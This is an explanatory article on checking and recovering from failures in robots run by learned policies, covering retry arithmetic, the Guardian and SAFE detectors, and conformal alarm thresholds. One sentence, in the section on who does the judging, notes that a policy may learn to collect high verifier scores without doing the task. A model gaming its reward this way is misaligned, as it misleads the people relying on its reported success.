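# Verification and recovery in robots with learned controllers: telling reliable components from unreliable ones

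## Preconditions, outcomes and the arithmetic of checking

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers used to write this software by hand, motion by motion. A learned policy is a neural network trained, often on recordings of people steering the robot through a task, to map camera images and joint positions to movements. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski et al., 2025) defines it as a function from the robot's state, plus an optional context such as a language command, to an action. The definition does not cover failure. If a mug slips out of the gripper, the policy receives the next camera image and outputs another action. Whether that action recovers the mug depends largely on whether training included anything similar.

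Nobody can inspect the network and certify that its next action will be good. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), distinguishes capability (the robot has shown that it can do the task) from reliability (it keeps succeeding when conditions vary). Agia attributes the gap to the open-ended variety of the world, distribution shift (situations unlike those in the training data) and small errors that compound. Much of the dissertation leaves the policy unchanged and adds monitors to detect problems and planners to choose sequences of skills that are likely to work together.

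Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and output actions. A VLA starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and answers in text, and is then trained further on robot data. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions produced at once. A robot can execute the whole chunk without using a new image, or it can instead execute only part of the chunk. Santhanam and colleagues ran Octo, a general-purpose policy that outputs chunks, and executed only the first action of each chunk before taking the next picture.

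A policy that keeps taking new pictures already runs in a loop, but it doesn't check whether the task was done. Here, *closing the loop* means putting a second, slower loop around the policy that acts, observes, checks, and then continues or recovers. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested loops of this type. A VLM planner looks at the scene and issues a short instruction, a VLA carries it out until some condition returns control, and the planner looks again. On long simulated tasks, the VLA alone succeeded 25% of the time, a carelessly built loop 41% and the best loop 67%. When a real two-armed robot sorted 15 pieces of fruit onto plates, the same three setups succeeded with 3, 9 and 12 pieces. The fruit test is a tiny sample, and the best loop also had a better planner and better scene descriptions, so checking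 doesn't account for all of the gain.

### One mug, and the words for what can go wrong

For example, a home robot clearing five objects from a breakfast table needs two skills (bounded behaviours that a planner can call by name) for each object. It picks the object up, then places it in the sink, so the whole task takes ten skills in a row.

A skill's *precondition* is what must be true before it starts for it to have a fair chance of succeeding. For "pick up the mug", the mug must be within reach and in clear view of the camera, and the gripper must be empty. The *postcondition* is what must be true afterwards for the skill to count as done. In this example, the gripper must be holding the mug clear of the table. A *verifier* is any procedure that scores the attempt, whether a person, a line of code or a neural network carries it out.

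Suppose the fingers close just beside the handle, but in the camera image the mug appears to be between them, so the verifier passes the attempt. This is a *false accept*, and the robot then moves to the sink and opens its empty gripper. Or suppose the grasp worked but the forearm hides the mug from the camera, so the verifier fails the attempt. This is a *false reject*, or false alarm, and the robot tries to pick up a mug it already holds.

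*Recovery* is what the system does after it detects a failure. It may retry, adjust its position first, stand a toppled mug upright, make a new plan, or stop and call a person. Santhanam and colleagues arranged three such responses from mild to drastic. Their robot first pauses for a few seconds, in case a hand is blocking the view and moves away. It then moves its arm slightly, and finally goes to a new starting pose, drawn from a model of the starts that had led to success, and begins again. Recovery starts when a camera image differs too much from stored images of normal runs. The added machinery raised success rates, but it also caused some recoveries when the robot could have carried on. Making any such threshold stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

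### What Shakey's programmers could write down

Checks of this kind are over fifty years old. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could plan routes and push boxes between rooms. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates the project from 1966 to 1972. One program, STRIPS, made Shakey's plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a fuller account.

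Each of Shakey's actions had a description written in logic. The precondition for going through a door was that the robot was in the first room and the door connected that room to the second. A "delete list" named the facts that the action made false (the robot's old location), and an "add list" named the facts that it made true (the new location). STRIPS used these descriptions to search for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. PLANEX also used them at every step to determine whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part of it was still necessary, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world.

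PLANEX used a table that showed, for any point in the plan, which facts the remaining steps needed but would not produce. It checked these sets of facts in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal's facts already held, it stopped. Otherwise it checked the facts needed for the last step alone, then for the last two steps, and so on until it found a set that held. It executed the first of the corresponding steps and then scanned the whole table again.

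With this procedure, the robot skips a step if somebody has already moved the box, because the scan lands further along the plan. If a push failed, the scan lands on the same step and the robot repeats it. If no set of facts holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. The stored plan has open slots in place of particular rooms and doors, so a repeat can differ from the first try. For example, a robot that finds one door locked might reach the same target through another room.

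But PLANEX checked facts in Shakey's internal model, which could be wrong. Fikes and colleagues listed inaccurate sensor data and mechanical error among the problems an executor must handle. A false fact in the model has the same effect as a false accept.

Preconditions and outcomes are harder to specify for learned skills. A programmer who writes a routine for going through doors knows what the routine requires, but nobody wrote the VLA's grasp. Its real precondition is the set of situations in which it works, which depends on the training data. Nobody has written that set out, and trials reveal it only gradually. It is also unclear when a learned skill has ended. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that a VLA outputs a continuous stream of actions with no built-in "done" signal, whereas a computer program exits and returns a code for success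 or failure.

Engineers therefore have to add a way to decide when a skill ends. Hu and colleagues compared three: returning control to the planner at fixed intervals, having the planner predict in advance how long the skill will take, and using a success detector. Prediction did worst, probably because a VLA's execution time varies too much. The detector did consistently well, but in the main simulated experiments it was a VLM with access to the simulator's internal state. A real robot has no such access and must detect success mostly from camera images.

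Wang and colleagues restore some of Shakey's bookkeeping in their system, Thea. Every manipulation skill has a plain-language description with preconditions ("target within reach, gripper empty") and a postcondition of a few sentences. The software runs an evaluator after every manipulation, and the planning model cannot skip this step and has no access to the postcondition. Only a confirmed outcome may change Thea's record of the scene. A confirmed pickup, for instance, marks the robot as holding the object and removes the object from its old place. The rule is sensible, but a false accept would still spread. If the evaluator wrongly confirmed that the robot had picked up a mug, the record would place the mug in the gripper, and every later decision would start from that error.

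### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of the ten skills works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Without checking, the robot needs all ten to work to clear the breakfast table, so it fails about two times in three, even though it looks good on any single skill.

With a perfect verifier and one retry, a skill fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. A sequence of ten such skills then succeeds 90% of the time, a large gain with no change to the policy.

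Real verifiers make mistakes. Wang and colleagues derive the general formula with a single accuracy figure for the evaluator, but the two kinds of mistake do different damage, so it helps to split them. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, a the false-accept rate (the share of failures that the verifier passes) and b the false-reject rate (the share of successes that it fails). An attempt triggers a retry with probability

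r = p·b + (1 − p)·(1 − a)

and the chance that a skill really succeeds and also passes the check, with one retry, is

s = p·(1 − b)·(1 + r).

Take a verifier that passes 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. Then r = 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.125, and s = 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.125 = 0.962. Over ten skills that gives 68%. (The formula counts a second rejection as failure, since the robot then stops and calls someone. If it carried on regardless after the second attempt, the figure would be 72%.)

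| Verifier and retries | One skill | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 90% | 35% |
| Perfect verifier, one retry | 99% | 90% |
| 20% false accepts, 5% false rejects, one retry | 96.2% | 68% |
| The same verifier, unlimited retries | 97.7% | 79% |
| Perfect verifier, one retry, half of all first failures incurable | 94.7% | 58% |

In the fourth row, the chance of success per skill with unlimited retries approaches p(1 − b) divided by p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded. Removing the false rejects raises the ten-skill ceiling only from 79% to 80%, while removing the false accepts raises it to 100%. Given enough time, a robot can recover from false rejects by retrying, but it won't retry a failure that the check missed.

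The formula leaves out the damage a false reject can do. It treats a needless retry as a fresh attempt, but the robot is already holding the mug and may well drop it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of software agents in business use, includes this "breakage" and states when checking helps. The chance that a step fails, times the chance that the loop catches and repairs the failure, must exceed the chance that the step succeeds, times the chance that a false alarm leads to a correction that spoils it. For the breakfast robot, the first product is 0.072 and the second is at most 0.045, so checking helps even if every needless retry ends with a broken mug. If the skill improves to 98% and the verifier stays the same, the gain shrinks to 0.016 and the possible loss grows to 0.049. The robot is then better off without the verifier if more than about a third of needless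 retries do damage.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and concede that a robot that re-executes the same policy unchanged may do worse. They still call their formula a lower bound because a well-designed system diagnoses the failure and adapts its next attempt. That argument applies only to well-designed systems, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given robot's diagnosis is good. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves that if a failed attempt leaves the policy's input unchanged, a deterministic policy makes the same choice on every retry. In the paper's example, the policy's preferred choice is right 70% of the time, so retries cannot raise the chance of completing a subtask above 70%.

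The last row of the table shows a milder version. It assumes that half of the first failures come from bad luck and half from situations in which the policy will always fail, such as a glass mug that it never locates properly. Even with a perfect verifier and a retry after every first failure, the ten-skill success rate drops from 90% to 58%.

A retry must also start from as good a state as the first attempt did, but a mug that the gripper knocked over may have rolled to the edge of the table. If the second attempt works only half the time, a robot with a perfect verifier clears the breakfast table in 60% of runs. Verifier errors can repeat as well. If the forearm hid the mug once, it will probably hide it again.

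The formula is too pessimistic because it treats every false accept as fatal. A system that re-examines the whole scene, as PLANEX did, may find the mug still on the table two steps later and go back for it. Hu and colleagues found that high error rates in the success detector did harm but moderate error did little, perhaps partly because their planner looks at the scene again before every instruction.

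Values for a and b are hard to measure. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports an audit of a verifier's "failed" verdicts. Of the 21 verdicts on which two annotators agreed, 20 were real failures. The paper concludes that the verifier almost never rejects a success, but 1 in 21 is the share of rejections that were wrong, whereas b is the share of successes that are rejected. On the breakfast robot, b is only 5%, but 36% of all rejections are wrong (0.045 out of 0.125) because successes are much more common than failures. An audit of rejections alone also does not measure false accepts.

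### Who does the judging

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and sorts them into four groups by the source of the judgment. *People* can look at the mug, compare two runs, or take over the controls when a run is going wrong. *Rules* are criteria set beforehand, such as the mug being more than ten centimetres above the table. *Trained models* include VLMs that receive a picture and a question about it. *The policy's own signals* include how uncertain its action predictions are, and engineers can calibrate an alarm threshold for such a signal.

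In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare these families on availability and credibility. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early in a run it arrives and how often one can request it. Credibility is how reliably a high score indicates that the robot did the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises.

The policy's own signals fit the claim best. They need almost no extra computation because the network already produces them, but they measure how familiar a situation is to the policy, so a failure that looks familiar can score well. Trained models also fit the claim. The survey cites tests in which leading multimodal models, used as judges, judged a failed attempt to open a drawer to be a success.

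Rules don't fit neatly into a trade-off between availability and credibility. In a simulator, a check on the mug's exact position takes almost no computation, can run at every instant and is correct about whatever it covers, so it is both highly available and highly credible. Wan and colleagues allow for this by adding that a rule is only as good as its criteria and its information about the scene, and on a real robot that information comes from imperfect perception. But then the difficulty lies more in knowing reliably where the mug is than in choosing a judge.

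Availability also combines properties that can vary separately, including how early a verdict comes, how credible it is and how much effort it takes. A person who watches the robot and grabs the controls just before the mug falls gives an early, credible verdict, but the watching takes a lot of effort. A rule that checks only the final state takes little effort but produces its verdict late. There is reason to trust early verdicts less, whoever gives them, because the outcome has not happened yet.

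The survey presents the trade-off as an observation about published work, not a theorem, and did not test it directly by running the four kinds of verifier on the same set of runs. Even the top of the scale is partly an assumption, because studies usually treat human labels as the truth and rarely report how often the humans were wrong. A verifier's credibility also varies with how it is used. In one case the survey describes, the same verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on computer-generated video than on recordings of real runs. Credibility can also fall during training, because the policy may learn to collect high scores without doing the task.

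The survey's most useful complaint for this arithmetic is that researchers usually report verifier error as a single rate of agreement with human labels, which does not separate false accepts from false rejects. On the breakfast robot, the verifier with 20% false accepts and 5% false rejects agrees with the truth 93.5% of the time. A verifier that passes everything agrees 90% of the time, but the robot clears the table no more often with it than with no verifier.

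## Guardian: a vision-language model judges plans and results

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a VLM with about eight billion parameters, solely to detect robot failures. Their paper reports false accepts and false rejects separately for some tests.

A robot system can call Guardian at two points. Before the robot moves, Guardian receives the task instruction, a front-view picture of the scene and the proposed plan, and outputs whether the plan is correct. After each step, it receives the instruction, a description of the step, and pictures from before and after, but no video of the movement in between, and outputs whether the step succeeded. If the breakfast robot's plan puts the mug in the sink before picking it up, the first check should reject the plan. If the gripper closes beside the handle, the second check should report that the step failed.

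Before each verdict, Guardian generates a short text that describes the pictures and compares them with the instruction. If the verdict is "failure", the planner gets this text as a hint for the next attempt.

### Earlier judges

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as question answering. They gave Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, a short clip and asked whether the robot had done the task. For a robot arm that inserted and removed gears, their trained version of Flamingo was less accurate than detectors built for those tasks alone, but its accuracy dropped much less when the camera position changed. For medium-gear insertion, the purpose-built detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 53%, close to guessing, while Flamingo's fell from 94% to 90%. Training was essential. On videos of people doing everyday tasks, untrained Flamingo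 scored 50%, which is chance, while the trained version reached 62% on new videos.

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) trained a VLM to judge whether a robot had failed and explain why. The 49,000 training examples came from altering successful demonstrations in a simulator so that they failed in seven ways, from a slipping grip to a wrong target. On RoboFail, a set of real-robot recordings, AHA's verdicts were right 64% of the time. AHA was also useful within other systems. In one that checks each step before starting the next, using it instead of an OpenAI model raised task success by 5% on average.

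*Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru, Naka and colleagues, 2024) tested a check of this kind in 25 unfamiliar settings, including kitchens. Its policies opened doors and drawers, picked up bags and tissues, and stood fallen bottles upright. After each attempt, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received frames from the robot's camera and answered yes or no to whether the attempt had succeeded. If the answer was no, the robot returned to its starting pose and tried again, up to ten tries in all. Success rose from 74.4% to 90%, and successful runs needed 1.31 tries on average. In 4.8% of runs, about half of the remaining failures, GPT-4o judged a failed attempt successful. Since about a quarter of attempts failed without the check, GPT-4o missed at most about one failed attempt in five.

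Newer models now outperform all three judges. General-purpose VLMs score well above chance on robot recordings without special training, and Guardian trains on altered real recordings as well as simulated ones. Later systems still use the check-and-retry loop, running it between household skills, but with a different model doing the checking.

### Why failures have to be manufactured

Most robot datasets consist of human demonstrations, which mostly succeed. Running a policy until it has failed thousands of times is slow and unsafe, and somebody has to label every run. Pacaud and colleagues therefore start from successful runs and turn them into failures, as Duan and colleagues did.

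The Guardian paper creates faulty plans by having a language model substitute a wrong object or destination, or by using a script to reorder the steps, delete one, or insert one that contradicts another. In a simulator, it can also change the movement itself so that the gripper stays open, closes in the wrong place, takes the wrong object, or leaves the right object in the wrong position or state.

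This doesn't work for recordings of real robots, because the movement has already happened and image-editing models still produce physically implausible pictures. Pacaud and colleagues instead create failures from unedited pictures in two ways. They may change the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a spoon in a pot becomes a failure because the instruction asks for the spoon beside the pot. Or they keep the instruction and show the starting picture twice, as if the robot had achieved nothing.

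The finished dataset has about 36,000 examples, split evenly between successes and failures. To test its realism, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each, and found a similar mix of failure types, but this check covers only simulation. No picture in the real-robot part of the training data shows a robot fumbling, such as a mug slipping out of its grip or a peg stopping just short of its hole. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) raise the related objection that a detector can score well on manufactured failures by recognising traces of how they were made.

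### Accuracy on real recordings

The main tests use three sets of real recordings that were not used in training. RoboFail contains failures that people produced by operating a robot remotely. For UR5-Fail, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy on a UR5 robot arm and labelled each step by hand, but they made the bad plans with their own procedure. RoboVQA mixes recordings of a robot, a human arm and a person using a grasping tool. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the number of examples in brackets. Cosmos-Reason2 is an Nvidia model for reasoning about physical scenes.

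| Judge | RoboFail results (153) | RoboFail plans (30) | UR5-Fail results (140) | UR5-Fail plans (140) | RoboVQA results (357) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 79% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, as released | 78% | 53% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, trained on Guardian's data | 82% | 70% | 65% | 83% | 77% |
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

Guardian beats GPT-4o by six points when judging results in RoboFail and RoboVQA, and by one example when judging plans in RoboFail. The two models tie on results in UR5-Fail, where the attempts came from a policy acting on its own. That test is the closest to ordinary robot operation, and Guardian's score on it is its lowest for judging results.

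The training improved the underlying model, InternVL3. Its accuracy, averaged over plans and results, rose from 65% to 78% on RoboFail, from 73% to 83% on UR5-Fail, from 75% to 85% on RoboVQA, and from 65% to 85% on new tasks in the simulator. Training on simulated failures alone lowered the RoboVQA score to 66%, so the altered real recordings are useful despite their limits.

How a judge receives its pictures also affects its score. Duan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 55% on RoboFail, below the 80% that Pacaud and colleagues measured for judging the results in that set. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely cause of the gap is that Duan and colleagues pasted all the pictures into a single grid. When Pacaud and colleagues did the same with their own model, its accuracy on results fell from 83% to 74%.

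### False accepts and false rejects

On four test sets, Pacaud and colleagues separate the errors. Guardian rejected 9% of successful executions and passed 24% of failed ones. It rejected 8% of valid plans and passed 15% of bad ones. (The paper calls the 9% its "false-positive rate", because it counts a detected failure as a positive. Etukuru and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error.)

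The false accepts are concentrated in a few types of failure. Guardian caught 96% of the cases with no progress and 89% of the missed grasps or pushes, but only 61% of the cases where the right object ended up in the wrong position or state. The 96% is less impressive because many of the no-progress cases show the same picture twice, and a simple pixel comparison would catch them.

These rates also mostly reflect manufactured failures, because the two manufactured sets contribute 2,000 of the 2,293 executions. The paper doesn't give the split for any real-robot set alone.

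Still, we can put the rates into the formula for the breakfast robot. With Guardian as the verifier and one retry, the robot clears the table in 58% of runs, compared with 35% without checking. Just over half of Guardian's alarms would be false, again because successes far outnumber failures.

### Connecting the judge to a robot

Pacaud and colleagues then added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a manipulation system in which a language model writes the plan and a separate policy carries out each step. Guardian checked the plan and every step, and the system could retry up to three times.

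Guardian reports simulated trials of ten unfamiliar tasks, each run 100 times. The average success rate was 45% without a judge, 49% with InternVL3 as released, 51% after training on failures and 54% with the written reasoning as well. A judge can trigger another attempt, but the policy still has to be able to do the task, and the gains were uneven. Success at sliding a block to a target rose from 7% to 31%, while success at closing a grill rose only from 11% to 18%.

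On a real arm, the robot put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. People disturbed half of the runs by moving an object or swapping it for a wrong one. The totals over the three tasks were:

| Judge | Successes in 60 undisturbed runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3 as released | 28 | 25 |
| InternVL3 with failure training | 41 | 33 |
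| Guardian (failure training and written reasoning) | 44 | 38 |

In the undisturbed runs, the judge without failure training made the robot worse. The difference of six runs in 60 could be chance, but the score fell on all three tasks, and Pacaud and colleagues attribute the fall to the model being poor at telling successes from failures. This looks like the damage from needless retries calculated in the breakfast arithmetic, but the paper doesn't report how many retries followed a false alarm, so the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

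In the disturbed runs, the poor judge raised the total from 9 to 25, so more than half of Guardian's gain there came from having any check, even a poor one. The experiment has no condition in which the system looks again and replans at fixed intervals without a judge, which might have recovered part of the same gain.

### Results on other people's robots

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges, including Guardian, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.50. Guardian scored 0.63, although the sources included two of its own datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, scored highest, at 0.77. Five specialised models could be compared directly with the general models they were built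 on, and all five did worse.

Part of Guardian's drop may come from a difference in format. Guardian was trained on single steps with a picture before and after, while most of the 14 sources are videos of whole attempts from one fixed camera. But specialised training also failed to carry over in a second study, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. On one robot model in the training data, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the model it started from. On recordings from eight settings outside the training data, the judge scored 78.2% and the starting model 79.4%.

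Chen's preprint also covers current general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 92% and 93% on the first robot and between 74% and 79% on the eight other settings. These scores are only roughly comparable with those of Chen's model, which received at least ten frames per attempt while the other three received four. Nobody had tuned the three general-purpose models to the first robot, so their lower scores on the other settings suggest that those recordings are harder to judge.

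The more common type of error also varies. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of a model that generates robot video, reports the opposite tendency for GPT-5. On 100 real clips, GPT-5 accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 34% of the successes. Its prompt allowed "success" only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may explain some of the strictness.

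For the breakfast robot, GPT-5's error rates would give a 15% success rate with one retry, far worse than no checking, because the formula counts a second rejection as a failure. With unlimited retries, the success rate would be 85% with GPT-5's error rates and 75% with Guardian's. A strict judge therefore suits a robot that has plenty of time and can repeat steps without doing harm.

### What a picture leaves out

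Some of these errors would remain even if the model interpreted images perfectly. When Etukuru and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether a robot had picked up a paper bag, the robot's own cameras often didn't show whether the gripper had the bag, and GPT-4o tended to judge failed pickups successful. Bag pickup was among the tasks their policies did best without checking, and the GPT-4o check improved it by only 4%, the smallest gain of the five tasks.

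Images don't show force either. In the same trials, the robot sometimes pulled a cloth drawer all the way out because the sagging that should have stopped it is hard to see. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges were close to perfect when success depended on an object visibly moving and close to chance when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded 0.60. A latch that looks closed but hasn't caught poses the same problem, though none of these studies tested latches. The nearest case is a cabinet door with a hole in it, which GPT-4o sometimes judged open when it was closed.

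Acting correctly on the wrong object is a different kind of error because the evidence is often in the image, and the judge has to match it to the instruction. For example, if two similar mugs are on the table and only one is dirty, picking up the wrong one without fumbling may look like a success. Guardian approved 15% of the executions that used a wrong object and 37% of the plans that named a wrong object.

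The question put to the model can be too narrow. To check tissue pickup, Etukuru and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the gripper had grasped the tissue and still held it in the last frame. In some runs the robot took the tissue but also pulled the box off the table, which GPT-4o wasn't asked about.

People also cannot always tell from a video whether a robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and 65 of them did not clearly show success or failure. The reported accuracy of about 93% on this collection covers only the other 135.

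### More views, more reasoning, touch

Extra camera views help the judge, and so do pictures taken during the attempt. A model trained with Guardian's recipe judged results with 83% accuracy when given separate pictures from several views, and 72% with a single view. In Chen's test on unfamiliar settings, the judge was scored on how well it ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 with ten frames and 0.78 with only the final frames.

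The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker. In Guardian, reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 83% on results and from 78% to 84% on plans, but it increased the time per verdict from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds. Accuracy probably rose more on plans because much of the evidence for judging them is in the text. Navasardyan and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce the judges' bias towards "success", and that wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the picture to the relevant spot improved their best judge by about two points.

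A study of Guardian's written reasoning suggests why more reasoning doesn't help much. An annotator read 300 examples and traced each wrong verdict to its first mistake. On the three real-robot test sets, 68% to 93% of the errors began with a wrong description of the picture. Further reasoning is unlikely to correct that description.

Touch and force sensors supply information that the camera lacks, but most of the evidence comes from policies that use touch to act. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), touch improved policies without a wrist camera by 60 percentage points at retrieving objects from an opaque bag and by 32 points at inserting a plug, but made no difference at placing a rigid block. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) reports that grasping in clutter succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with touch and force sensing, compared with 14 of 25 with vision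 alone.

*CoTacWAM* (2026) uses a small network to estimate whether an attempt is failing, based on the forces on both fingertips and the recent motion of the arm and gripper. A single force reading would not be enough, because a plug meets strong resistance both when it enters the socket and when it hits the panel beside it. The detector therefore uses the history leading up to the resistance. It reports a failure only if its score stays above a threshold calibrated for each task for a sustained time.

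## SAFE: predicting failure from a policy's internal state

Guardian judges a step only after it has ended, by which time the robot may already have dropped the mug. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for VLAs that uses the policy's internal signals to update a failure score every time the policy chooses an action. The score is a single number that should rise when a run is heading for failure, and computing it adds less than a millisecond to each choice. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

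Engineers trained and tested most earlier detectors on a single task each. A VLA regularly receives new instructions, so Gu and colleagues trained one detector on several tasks and also tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

### From hidden states to a score

A VLA is a stack of layers, each of which outputs long lists of numbers called vectors. SAFE takes the vectors from the last layer, just before the network turns them into actions. This layer produces several vectors for each action choice, and SAFE combines them into one, for example by averaging.

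To find out whether these vectors contain information about failure, Gu and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions for π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Vectors from failing runs of different tasks gathered in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and the vectors then moved into this zone.

A small network turns the history of vectors into a score. One version, SAFE-MLP, converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the results since the start of the run, so the score can only rise. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, carries a memory from one moment to the next. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again if the run recovers.

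Training requires both successful and failed runs, but each run needs only one label, success or failure, and nobody has to mark when the failure began. Training raises the score at every moment of a failed run and lowers it at every moment of a successful one. If the breakfast robot drops the mug in the eighth second, the seven good seconds before the drop also count as failure.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen tasks

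Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. They ran each task 50 times per policy and kept three tasks out of the detector's training. In SimplerEnv, a second simulated test, they used four tasks for each of two robots and held out one task per robot. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three of the 13.

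LIBERO ends a run when the robot finishes the task or time runs out, so run length alone would be enough to separate failures from successes. To remove this shortcut, Gu and colleagues cut all runs of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before scoring them.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

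| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Best rival, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| π0 (reimplemented), SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

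In simulation, SAFE-MLP averages 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. The rival method with the best average only checks whether the current vector lies closer to stored vectors from failed runs or successful ones. It also averages 0.81 on seen tasks, but 0.74 on unseen ones. Much of SAFE's accuracy therefore comes from the vectors and the failure data, and the trained network helps mainly with new tasks. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the results depend heavily on which tasks the team held out. For π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP's unseen score had a standard deviation of 0.12 across splits.

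The real arm is the hardest test. SAFE-MLP outperforms the other methods there, but its score on unseen tasks is closer to chance than to its score on seen tasks.

To measure how early the alarm comes, Gu and colleagues had a person watch recordings of failed runs and mark when somebody should have stepped in. In LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP often raised the alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. An alarm that early must reflect the task or the starting scene, since the robot hasn't yet had time to slip or miss a grasp. The detector has therefore partly learned which situations are hard for the policy. That is useful to know before a run, but these early alarms don't show that the detector would notice a slip.

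### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses only the ranking of past scores. Suppose the breakfast robot picks up the mug successfully 19 times with the finished detector running. The engineers record each run's highest score and set the alarm to go off only when a new score exceeds all 19.

The robot then makes a twentieth successful run. If all 20 runs come from the same pool, so that every order of them is equally likely, each run is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run sets off the alarm only if it contains the highest score, which happens at most 1 time in 20. Ties can only lower this rate. This holds for any detector, good or bad, and for any distribution of scores.

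To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, engineers take the highest score from each of n successful runs, sort these scores from low to high, and set the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 runs and α = 10%, this is position 18, the second-largest score. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected. An unusually smooth set gives a threshold that is too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 runs miss the top tenth of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.9^19, or about 13.5%.

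A single threshold for the whole run would be crude, because even a good run may have a higher score during the grasp than while the robot carries the mug. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that varies over time. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, spell out the recipe. From some of the successful runs they compute the average score μ(t) at each moment and the typical spread σ(t) around it. They then reduce each remaining successful run to one number, its largest excess over the average, measured in spreads:

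D = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Ranking these numbers in the same way as the 19 highest scores above gives a cut-off h, and the threshold at time t is μ(t) + h·σ(t). Suppose h is 2. If the score averages 0.30 during the grasp with a spread of 0.10, the threshold there is 0.50. If it averages 0.10 during the carry with a spread of 0.02, the threshold is 0.14. A score of 0.20 is then normal during the grasp but sets off the alarm during the carry.

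This argument considers only successful runs, so the guarantee covers only false alarms. If a random number generator replaced the detector, successful runs would still set off the alarm at most 1 time in 20, but so would failed runs, and the robot would miss at least 95% of its failures. In the breakfast arithmetic, conformal prediction caps b, the false-reject rate, but doesn't limit a, the false-accept rate.

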